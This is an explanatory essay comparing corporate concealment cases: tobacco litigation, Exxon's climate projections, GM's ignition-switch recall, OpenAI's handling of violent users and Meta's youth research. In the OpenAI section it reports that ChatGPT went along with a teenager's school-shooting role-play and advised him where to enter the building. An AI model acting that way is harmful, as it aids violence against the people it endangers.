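Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. Roberta Walburn, who represented Minnesota against the industry, wrote that the companies gave plaintiffs' lawyers virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s.

The first large release was a leak. In May 1994, a few weeks after the seven executives testified, a box of about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied the documents, which included Yeaman's memo. Brown & Williamson said the documents were stolen and sued to get them back. It lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

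Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota had meanwhile sued the industry. Ciresi Conlin's *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that they obtained more than 30 million pages in four years of litigation. The companies fought all the way to the US Supreme Court to withhold documents as privileged. They lost, and 39,000 of the disputed documents began to appear at the trial in April 1998.

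The companies settled for $7 billion on May 8, just before the Minnesota jury was due to deliberate, so the jury never ruled on what their files proved. The companies also agreed to open the files to the public at depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England. A settlement with other states later that year required most of the companies to post their documents online.

### What Judge Kessler found

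A court did rule on them in a case that the federal government brought in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes. The government alleged mail and wire fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the government had to show that the companies' denials were more than mistakes. Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months.

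The companies argued that the alleged frauds had ended long ago and that the 1998 settlement made new ones unlikely. Kessler ruled against them in August 2006, finding that they had falsely denied and minimized the harm from smoking for decades and were reasonably likely to break the law again. She found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result a largely moral victory, because an earlier appeals ruling had barred her from imposing heavy financial penalties.

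In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that the manufacturers had committed fraud, along with most of her orders. It told her to dismiss the industry's two trade bodies from the case and to reconsider a few of the remedies. The Supreme Court declined in June 2010 to hear appeals from either side, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

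### Tests for other companies

The tobacco cases suggest that evidence of another company hiding a finding should include a dated result, a named person who received it, and a later public statement contradicting it by someone who had the result. The public statement matters most, because without it the company's silence may result from how it was organized rather than from an intent to hide the finding.

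On appeal, the companies argued that Judge Kessler had pieced together an intent to deceive from facts that different employees knew. The appeals court held that she could reasonably infer that the senior people behind the companies' statements knew they were false. It did not rely on any collective intent.

Few of the famous documents pass all three tests on their own. Teague's survey has a date but no proven link to Darr. The rat study has a date and a recipient, Osdene, but he did not write the company's 2002 denial. Kessler could infer knowledge because she had five decades of documents and statements that fitted the same pattern, whereas a single leaked memo would be much weaker evidence.

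A gap in a company's files doesn't necessarily show that it was unaware of a risk, since someone may have destroyed the documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*, Judge Kessler found in 2004 that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

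## Comparing research with public statements: Exxon and climate change

The case against the tobacco companies rested largely on individual memos. Exxon's climate documents can be compared with its public statements more systematically, because there are enough of them to analyze quantitatively and several contain forecasts that can be checked against measured temperatures. In 2015 journalists published internal papers showing that Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since 1977. ExxonMobil, formed by the 1999 merger of Exxon and Mobil, said the press had cherry-picked statements. It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and invited people to read the documents for themselves.

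Two Harvard historians of science, Supran and Oreskes, took up the invitation. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), they compared 187 texts by the three companies to see whether the companies' public statements matched what they told scientists and what they said internally.

### Coding the documents

Supran and Oreskes used content analysis, which applies fixed rules to each document so that the results can be counted. The 187 documents included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion pieces, which ran in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004. The researchers marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans, then gave each document an overall position, counting it as mixed if it had both kinds of passage. A paper could acknowledge warming implicitly, for instance by assuming that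 greenhouse gases cause it.

Some doubt was reasonable at the time, so they excused doubts that warming was happening if the document dated from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that humans were causing it if the document dated from 1995 or earlier. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, first reached each conclusion.

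One of the two authors coded every document. To check whether the results depended on who did the coding, both authors separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.85.

| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Other positions |
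|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 of 72 | 39 (83%) | 5 mixed, 2 reasonable doubt, 1 doubt |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 16 (80%) | 3 reasonable doubt, 1 other |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 35 of 47 | 23 (66%) | 6 mixed, 6 doubt |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 3 (12%) | 21 doubt (81%), 2 mixed |

If the excused doubts are counted, the share of internal documents that simply acknowledge human-caused warming falls from 80% to 17%, while 61% are mixed and 22% doubt it. Excusing those doubts moves mixed documents into the acknowledging group, which widens the contrast with the advertisements even though it looks generous to Exxon.

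The unfiltered figures probably better reflect what people at Exxon thought in the early 1980s. A 1982 internal briefing said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the advertorials reflected only the doubts in this mixed internal discussion, which is a more modest charge than saying that Exxon was certain and lied.

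### Scoring the forecasts

Counting positions can show that two sets of documents differ in tone, but not how good the company's science was. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the company's temperature projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

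To test accuracy, they fitted one straight line to the temperatures each document projected, from its publication to 2019 or the end of the projection, whichever came first, and another to the temperatures observed over the same years. The slope of each line is the warming per decade. They called a projection accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

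A good climate model can fail this test because its users guessed wrongly how much fuel the world would burn. The second version of the test corrects for this by asking how much warming the model produced for a given amount of extra heat trapped in the atmosphere, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF, where ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₂ / C₁)

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees, ΔF is the extra heating in watts per square meter, and C₁ and C₂ are the carbon dioxide concentrations at the start and end. If a model projects 0.6 °C of warming while carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, then ΔF is about 1.0 and the implied warming is about 2.2 °C per doubling. Supran and colleagues compared the modeled warming per doubling with the value implied by the observed record.

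Ten of the 16 projections passed the first version and 12 passed the second. Several projections came from the same graph with different emissions assumptions, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table once, which gave 10 of 12 and 9 of 12. Their summary figure of 63 to 83% is the range of these four results. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, practically the same as the 0.19 ± 0.03 °C from 18 academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007.

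The accuracy test has a weakness, which is that a vague forecast passes more easily than a precise one. A skill score measures instead how much closer a forecast came than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of a forecast of no change)

If the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, a forecast of 0.15 °C is off by 0.05 °C and a forecast of no change is off by 0.20 °C. The first error is a quarter of the second, so the first forecast has a skill of 75%. A forecast of 0.45 °C would have a skill of −25%, because it would be less accurate than a forecast of no change.

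The 16 projections scored 67% on average. Those from the company's own models averaged 72%, compared with 69% for the academic and government models. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's 1982 projection scored 82% but narrowly failed the accuracy test, so it is worth reporting both measures. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming and scored −49% after the correction for emissions.

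These scores are limited evidence of what Exxon knew at the time. Nobody at the company could have known in 1982 how well a forecast would match the temperatures of 2019, and an executive who doubted a forecast that later came true may have been sincere. The scores do show that Exxon's scientists were as well informed as anyone, so the company cannot claim that its own research was poor. The scientists' views at the time are better evidence of what the company knew. According to Supran and colleagues, none of them ever suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

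### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil has always denied suppressing research, and its list of journal articles is strong evidence for that denial. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress climate science and conclude that it contributed to the field. Their complaint is that its research and its advertorials carried different messages to different audiences. Half of the company's peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer, which suggests a readership of tens to hundreds, and most were too technical for a general reader. The advertorials cost roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars and reached a newspaper audience in the millions.

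The most serious objection is that the study obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies before their merger. Swarup (2020), a vice president at ExxonMobil, made this objection on the company's behalf in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. Before the merger, Mobil ran the advertorials, while Exxon produced most of the research in the comparison. A Mobil advertisement that contradicted an Exxon memo does not show bad faith if nobody at Mobil had seen the memo.

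Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that the merged company inherited responsibility for both of its predecessors. That may settle who should pay, but it doesn't show which company knew about the risks. Their evidence about Mobil itself is more convincing. In a 1983 status report, Mobil said that doubling carbon dioxide could cause average warming of 1.7 to 3.3 °C, while noting considerable uncertainty about the effects. In 1995 it co-wrote a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, stating that contrarian theories offered no convincing arguments against the standard account of greenhouse warming. Two years later, Mobil told New York Times readers in an advertorial that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play."

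The advertisements continued after the merger. Of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 12 expressed doubt.

Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials. Supran and Oreskes replied that most of the others were about different subjects, and in a 2020 addendum they searched a much larger set of 1,448 advertisements. They now had 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, and 28 of these (72%) expressed doubt, down from 81% in the original study but still a majority.

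ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University to challenge the study's method, and she wrote a negative review. Supran and Oreskes object that the company commissioned the review for its defense in court, that no peer-reviewed journal has published it, and that Swarup disputed none of their codings of the 187 documents. Her fee is a reason to read the review carefully, but it does not show that she was wrong.

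In a statement, ExxonMobil called Supran and Oreskes's study "inaccurate and preposterous", said activists had paid for it and written it, and maintained that the company's public statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. The Rockefeller Family Fund did pay for part of the work, and Supran and Oreskes have since given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But they published the passages on which they based each classification, so skeptical readers can check whether a given advertisement expresses doubt.

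ExxonMobil won its clearest legal victory in New York in December 2019. The state's attorney general had accused it of securities fraud, claiming that it told investors it was planning for one set of future climate costs while using lower ones internally. After a trial without a jury, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved that the company misled investors. He noted that he was deciding a securities fraud case, not a climate change case. Supran and Oreskes had taken no view on the state's investigation. The ruling does not affect their main comparison, because the trial was about how the company accounted for future costs, not whether its advertisements misrepresented the science.

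### Suppressed or downplayed

The record as a whole is better described as downplaying than as concealment. Exxon's scientists published in journals, worked with academics and helped write IPCC reports, so the central finding was never secret. The company did keep some individual documents secret. For example, it marked its 1982 briefing as proprietary, although Exxon scientists published similar projections three years later.

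A finding can also count as suppressed if people who knew of it contradicted it in public, and a few statements come close to that. Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, co-wrote the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activity. In 2002 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a speech that "we in ExxonMobil" did not believe the science linking fossil fuels to warming had been demonstrated. Raymond may have honestly disagreed with the IPCC, but he was speaking for the whole company, including the scientist who had helped write the summary.

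It is less clear who approved the advertisements and what they had read. A 1988 Exxon memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, so the emphasis was deliberate. Supran and colleagues also cite a record of an August 1982 meeting on carbon dioxide that lists Exxon's public affairs staff alongside its scientists. Both documents come from Exxon before the merger, and neither shows that the people who wrote a particular advertorial knew it was misleading.

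The company's silence about some consequences is harder to interpret. Twenty-four of the documents touched on the possibility that limits on emissions would leave fossil fuels unusable, but no advertorial mentioned it. Advertisements are an unlikely place for such a warning. Shareholder reports would be a better place to look, but Supran and Oreskes did not examine them.

### Other companies and the lawsuits

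Researchers have since found signs of early knowledge elsewhere in the industry. Supran and colleagues list document studies that date awareness of global warming to the 1950s at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, to the 1960s in the coal industry, to the 1970s at Ford, General Motors and the French oil company Total, and to the 1980s at Shell. Awareness alone is a weaker charge than the one against Exxon. When the physicist Edward Teller warned the Institute in 1959, it had reason to suspect a risk but had not yet measured it.

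Dozens of states, cities and counties have used such documents to sue oil companies for deceiving the public. The leading case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor over the local costs of climate change. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss Boulder’s climate suit* (2026). Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

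The justices heard arguments on October 5, 2026. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, so a 4–4 tie is possible, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* says a tie would let Boulder's case go ahead. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide what happens to more than two dozen similar claims. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* says a decision is expected before July 2027. It may not come until the middle of that year, so most of these claims will probably still be unresolved at the end of 2026.

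State courts have disagreed in the meantime. By early 2026, Honolulu's lawsuit was moving ahead in Hawaii, while courts had dismissed those brought by Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate Litigation*. A New Jersey appeals court then paused that state's appeal until the Boulder ruling.

The Supreme Court is considering whether federal law bars these state claims, not whether Exxon deceived anyone. The justices may conclude that they cannot hear the appeal yet. If Boulder's case goes forward, discovery could show who approved the companies' public statements and what research those people had seen.

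### Matching a claim to a finding

Some comparisons that critics draw are weaker than they look. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said the models were not good enough to tell what the climate would be like with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection gives about 1.3 °C of extra warming for almost exactly that difference, but it was made 33 years before his statement.

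Company documents from 1979 to 1985 predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. A 2004 advertorial said that scientific uncertainty still limited anyone's ability to measure the human role in recent warming. Supran and colleagues also treat this as a contradiction, but the comparison is slightly off because the documents predicted a detection rather than reporting one. The IPCC reports that Kheshgi worked on are better evidence against the advertorial, because they addressed the human role in recent warming and the latest had appeared only three years earlier.

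The method therefore requires a finding and a public claim about the same quantity, from roughly the same period. The finding could be a temperature projection or an AI model's score on a safety test. The company should also have produced the finding itself, or at least have had it when it made the claim.

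## Telling deliberate suppression from organizational silence

Some of ExxonMobil's advertisements may have contradicted its scientists' findings without anyone lying, if the people who approved the advertisements had never seen those findings. Research on organizations explains how a finding can fail to reach the people making such decisions. At General Motors, organizational silence about a faulty ignition switch in its small cars turned into concealment.

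### How a finding gets lost

The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term organizational silence in a 2000 article. They argued that employees often know about a problem but keep it from their superiors because they believe speaking up will change nothing and may hurt them. They traced these beliefs to managers who fear criticism and assume they know best. Such managers centralize decisions and create few channels for bad news, so employees learn to keep quiet without anyone ordering them to. The article was theoretical, so it doesn't show how common this kind of silence is.

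Employees who do speak up may still fail to reach the people who need to know. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She used the term *structural secrecy* for the way specialization, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from understanding what others in their organization know. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets since 1981. Engineers reported the damage, but each level of review passed a shorter summary to the next, so senior officials mostly heard about a problem that the engineers had already judged acceptable.

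The engineers had reached that judgment through what Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*. The original design allowed for no damage to the seals. When a shuttle returned safely with slightly burned seals, engineers analyzed the damage, concluded there was a margin of safety, and treated that much damage as acceptable on the next flight. After several years, they were accepting damage they would probably have rejected at the start.

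The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers disputed their data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the officials with final authority never heard about the disagreement. Many people concluded that the NASA managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that they had followed NASA's rules on what to report to their superiors and did not think they were hiding anything.

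Her explanation is less convincing for the managers who had received a clear warning. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his own managers that a seal failure could cost lives. NASA's structure may explain why such warnings carried so little weight, but some of the people who read them were still at fault.

### General Motors before 2012

In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other GM models, the ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have disabled the airbags. GM admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern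 District of New York.

GM had evidence that the switch was weak before it sold any cars with it. The company's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimeters, and early versions failed the supplier's tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) said that a single engineer had decided to approve the switch and that the colleagues who investigated the Cobalt did not learn of the decision until 2013.

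Some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in Off or Accessory, but the engineers who looked into stalling complaints in 2004 and 2005 did not realize this. They decided that stalling was not a safety issue, so they felt free to weigh each repair against its cost. They closed their first inquiry in March 2005 because no fix represented "an acceptable business case", and later rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. One manager had argued that the loss of steering and brakes was itself a potential safety problem that GM should fix regardless of cost, but he was overruled.

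GM had a committee that should have caught the connection with the airbags. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explained that the committee's members came from different engineering specialties so that they could recognize when a fault in one part affected another. A presentation to the committee on March 1, 2005, listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

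Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that Valukas found the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and could not tell who had made the decisions. According to the Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, he also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. He found that employees were reluctant to report problems to their superiors or put safety concerns on paper. This resembles the climate Morrison and Milliken described, and it makes GM's files harder to interpret, because a memo may be missing only because nobody wanted to write it.

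Some of GM's conduct in this period was deliberate. In February 2005, the company sent dealers a notice about the problem that used the word "stall". When a formal bulletin replaced it later that year, a senior manager in the group that investigated safety problems had the word left out to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. But the manager does not seem to have known about the airbags, and NHTSA had agreed that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. He hid a complaint that might have led to an investigation, which is serious, but he probably wasn't suppressing a finding that the cars had a safety defect.

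In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one for new cars. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the same part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. For years, investigators could not explain why the airbag failures were concentrated in older cars. Valukas said that the engineer had concealed the change, but GM had an internal record of it and other engineers knew. One man's concealment therefore led to organizational silence, in which investigators lacked information that GM already had.

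People outside GM were the first to link the key's position to airbag failures. In February 2007, a Wisconsin police officer reported that it seemed to have stopped the airbags from inflating in a crash that killed two teenagers. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that April, citing GM's own bulletin. GM started tracking similar crashes that year after NHTSA asked about them, but the group responsible for investigating safety problems did not follow up.

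### When GM's silence became concealment

GM's failure to report the defect became concealment in the spring of 2012. Company lawyers handling claims over the crashes had pressed for an investigation, and in late March a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, so they sent a colleague to buy a fishing scale to measure the force. The next day, an electrical engineer told his boss that the switch was probably the cause of the airbag failures. That same day, his boss told the company's safety attorney and the senior manager who had kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin.

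On May 15, the electrical engineer presented his conclusion at a meeting chaired by a vice president and attended by GM's safety director. On May 22, tests with better equipment confirmed that most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below GM's specification. After that, GM could not plausibly blame a lack of communication, because the finding had reached people who could start a recall.

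Federal rules required GM to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. GM took about 20 months to report the ignition switch defect, and one of the 15 acknowledged deaths occurred during the delay. Staff discussed the switch in "offline" meetings outside the formal recall process. In 2005, they had promptly brought the stalling complaints into that process, even though they considered that problem less serious.

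The staff involved had practical reasons for waiting. They wanted an affordable repair, enough parts for it, and a full explanation of why later cars seemed unaffected. In December 2013, the manager handling the matter in the recall process warned against announcing a defect that GM could not yet fix. But GM could have told owners in the meantime to remove everything except the car key from their key rings, as it had advised through its dealers in 2005.

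Those reasons also do not explain what GM told its regulator. On October 22, 2012, the safety director and others met NHTSA officials and gave the impression that GM's recall process was prompt and uniform. The safety director had attended the May 15 meeting, so someone who knew about the defect helped give this misleading account. At another meeting in November 2013, GM said that its recall decisions in 2012 had taken an average of 13 days after a problem entered the formal process. The switch had entered that process two days before the meeting, and the decision to recall it took 87 days.

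GM's procedures made the delay easier. No employee could report a defect to NHTSA until a committee of three vice presidents had decided there was one. Keeping the ignition switch off the committee's agenda postponed that decision, though several senior people already knew the switch was defective.

Four kinds of evidence help to separate suppression from organizational silence:

| Evidence | GM in 2005 | GM from spring 2012 |
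|---|---|---|
| How far the finding traveled | Safety staff knew about the stalling but apparently not the airbag failures | The safety director, the safety attorney and a vice president had heard the airbag explanation |
| Whether someone with authority decided | Managers decided that stalling was not a safety issue | Managers kept a known defect outside the recall process |
| Whether anyone changed the records | A senior manager kept "stall" out of the bulletin | GM admitted no new editing, but the unchanged part number still hid the 2006 repair |
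| Whether the speaker had been briefed | The people who approved the public statement knew about the stalling | The safety director knew about the airbag failures when meeting NHTSA |

The 2005 bulletin shows why edited records alone do not prove intent. They suggest that someone had something to hide, but they do not show what that person knew. By 2012, a speaker who had been briefed was giving misleading assurances about the same kind of danger, which is much stronger evidence of intent.

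### Two accounts of the same company

Valukas's report came out in June 2014, more than a year before GM settled the criminal case. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), subcommittee chairman Tim Murphy said Valukas had found incompetence and neglect but no apparent cover-up. Representative Diana DeGette noted that the report cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the board of having known about the defect beforehand, but she called it alarming that senior executives might not have known. Barra called the findings "brutally tough" and promised to act on all the recommendations, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

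The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) objected that Valukas's report amounted to a corporate defense against criminal charges. It said he had left out material showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, the decisions of 2005 look much worse. GM had commissioned the report, and Valukas later helped represent the company in the criminal settlement. Still, he interviewed more than 230 witnesses, and much of what he found about the early years reappears in the facts GM admitted to prosecutors.

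In September 2015, prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA from the spring of 2012 to February 2014, and with wire fraud. GM gave up $900 million and accepted an outside monitor under the agreement described in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM complied. GM's statement of facts is therefore a formal admission, but it was not tested at trial.

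The admission is consistent with much of Valukas's account. GM admitted that "certain GM personnel", including supervisors and lawyers, knew about the defect, but not that Barra or the board did. The present company also denied responsibility for anything before July 2009, when its predecessor was in bankruptcy. Valukas had told senators that others would have to decide whether anyone was civilly or criminally liable.

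### Adding up what employees know

US courts sometimes treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. Lawyers usually trace this *collective knowledge* doctrine to a 1987 appeal by the Bank of New England. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff when they divide up the work.

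The doctrine fits GM's early years. By 2005, some employees knew that the key slipped, and others knew that the airbags would not work with the key in Accessory. Together, these facts meant the cars had a deadly defect. But perhaps nobody working on the complaints knew both facts, in which case they could not have decided to hide the danger, because they had not recognized it.

Courts have therefore been reluctant to infer intent in the same way. The bank's crime required a willful violation, and the appeals court looked for separate evidence of willfulness, including the bank's indifference to its duties. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a false-claims verdict against the contractor Science Applications International because the trial judge's instructions let jurors find guilty knowledge by combining what separate employees knew. The same court had avoided relying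 on collective intent in the tobacco case a year earlier.

GM's used-car sales show the difference. From the spring of 2012 until about May 2013, GM certified that used cars had passed safety checks, including checks of the ignition system, and about 800 people bought certified cars with the defective switch. GM admitted that it misled consumers. However, the statement of facts does not say that whoever issued the certificates had heard about the switch. The safety director's meeting with NHTSA is better evidence of intent because it does not depend on combining what two people knew.

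There is a good argument for the doctrine of combining what a company's employees knew. Without it, a company could protect itself by making sure that no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Philip Morris did something similar with its Cologne laboratory, and that arrangement is itself evidence of intent. GM's divisions look more like ordinary bureaucracy, and the facts GM admitted do not show that anyone designed the divisions to keep the airbag connection from investigators.

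### Two reports about OpenAI

The same questions apply to two reported matters at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One concerns when the company alerts police to potentially violent users, which the Wall Street Journal reported on, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article summarized by Mint. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to agree on criteria. Investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that OpenAI typically referred to the police. The legal team, reportedly echoing the views of chief executive Sam Altman, argued for more user privacy. The company also said that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

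In one case, a user described gun violence over several days, and employees who feared a real attack urged OpenAI to alert the police, but its leaders decided not to. In February 2026, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

If this description is accurate, organizational silence does not explain OpenAI's failure to report the user's account, because the warning reached people with authority and they made a decision. They deliberately withheld information, but calling it a suppressed finding, as in the tobacco cases, would go too far, because the information concerned one person's private conversations and the report gives no sign that OpenAI publicly contradicted it. OpenAI's privacy argument was also a general one about where to set the threshold, and the report does not show how much it influenced this decision.

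The decision is also easier to criticize in hindsight. OpenAI's leaders had also declined to report a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun. Employees knew of no violence he had committed since. The two cases may have looked similar to the leaders at the time, although a warning can be serious enough to report even if no attack follows.

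Altman later wrote a letter apologizing to the community for not alerting the police. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safety procedures and would now refer the same account to police. The change supports the view that the earlier failure was the decision not to alert them, since employees had already identified the danger. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

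In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly went along with the fantasy for hours and advised the teenager on where to enter the building. OpenAI could study how often its model does this and publish the rate without identifying any users, so privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold that rate than to keep a conversation confidential.

The second matter is a backlog of flagged conversations that, according to former OpenAI staff, went back months. An unread flag gives a company reason to suspect a danger but is not a finding, so a dangerous conversation still in the queue would be closest to an unstudied risk. It would be organizational silence if a reviewer had read the conversation but the warning never reached anyone who could act.

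The backlog is harder to excuse, because the people managing the queue would have known about it. A shortage of reviewers might explain it for a while. If executives had refused to hire more because they did not want to know what the conversations contained, that would be deliberate avoidance. The former employees' accounts alone cannot establish whether this happened. Dated reports on the size of the queue, requests for more staff, and the names of whoever turned them down would help. Lawyers in the self-harm cases against OpenAI have good reason to ask for these records.

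## Meta's research on young users

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent years studying how its products affect young people. Much of that research is now public because of leaks and lawsuits in which the company had to hand over internal records. The studies differ in how strong their results were and in what Meta did with them, although critics tend to describe them all as buried research.

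### The Instagram documents of 2021

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Meta, then called Facebook. The company's researchers had run focus groups, diary studies and surveys, some of them with teenagers in the US and Britain. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another slide reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

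The blunter slide overstates the result. The 32% is a share of the girls who felt bad about their bodies, not of all girls. If 40% of girls felt that way, about 13% of all girls (0.40 × 32%) blamed Instagram. The figure also relies on the girls' own view of the cause, and a survey without a comparison group cannot show how they would have felt without Instagram.

Facebook said the Journal had picked out a few findings and cast them in a negative light. The company published two of the presentations with its own notes. It pointed out that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers, and that in 11 of the 12 areas on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. These are fair criticisms of the "one in three" headline, but they do not explain why the company kept the research private.

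The Journal reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited it. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with other people can benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked him for the company's internal research on young people. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of its studies. The company said it knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time is too much, and that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

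Zuckerberg's statement to Congress was compatible with the research, since many teenagers did report benefits, but it downplayed the risks by leaving out the bad results. The letter to the senators is better evidence of a suppressed finding because the senators had asked for exactly this material. Protecting frank discussion is a real reason for confidentiality, but the company could have shown the senators the studies in private. Facebook withheld a modest finding about what teenagers believed, and the documents do not show that it had proved Instagram harmful.

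### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He later told the Senate about a large 2021 survey that asked users about their experiences on Instagram in the previous seven days. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in that time. Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other senior executives about the problem in October 2021, on the day Haugen testified to the Senate.

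Meta's public reports used a different measure, the share of all content views that broke its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, it put bullying and harassment at 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. That sounds negligible, but a teenager who sees 100 posts a day sees 700 a week. If 0.05% of them are bullying and they are spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

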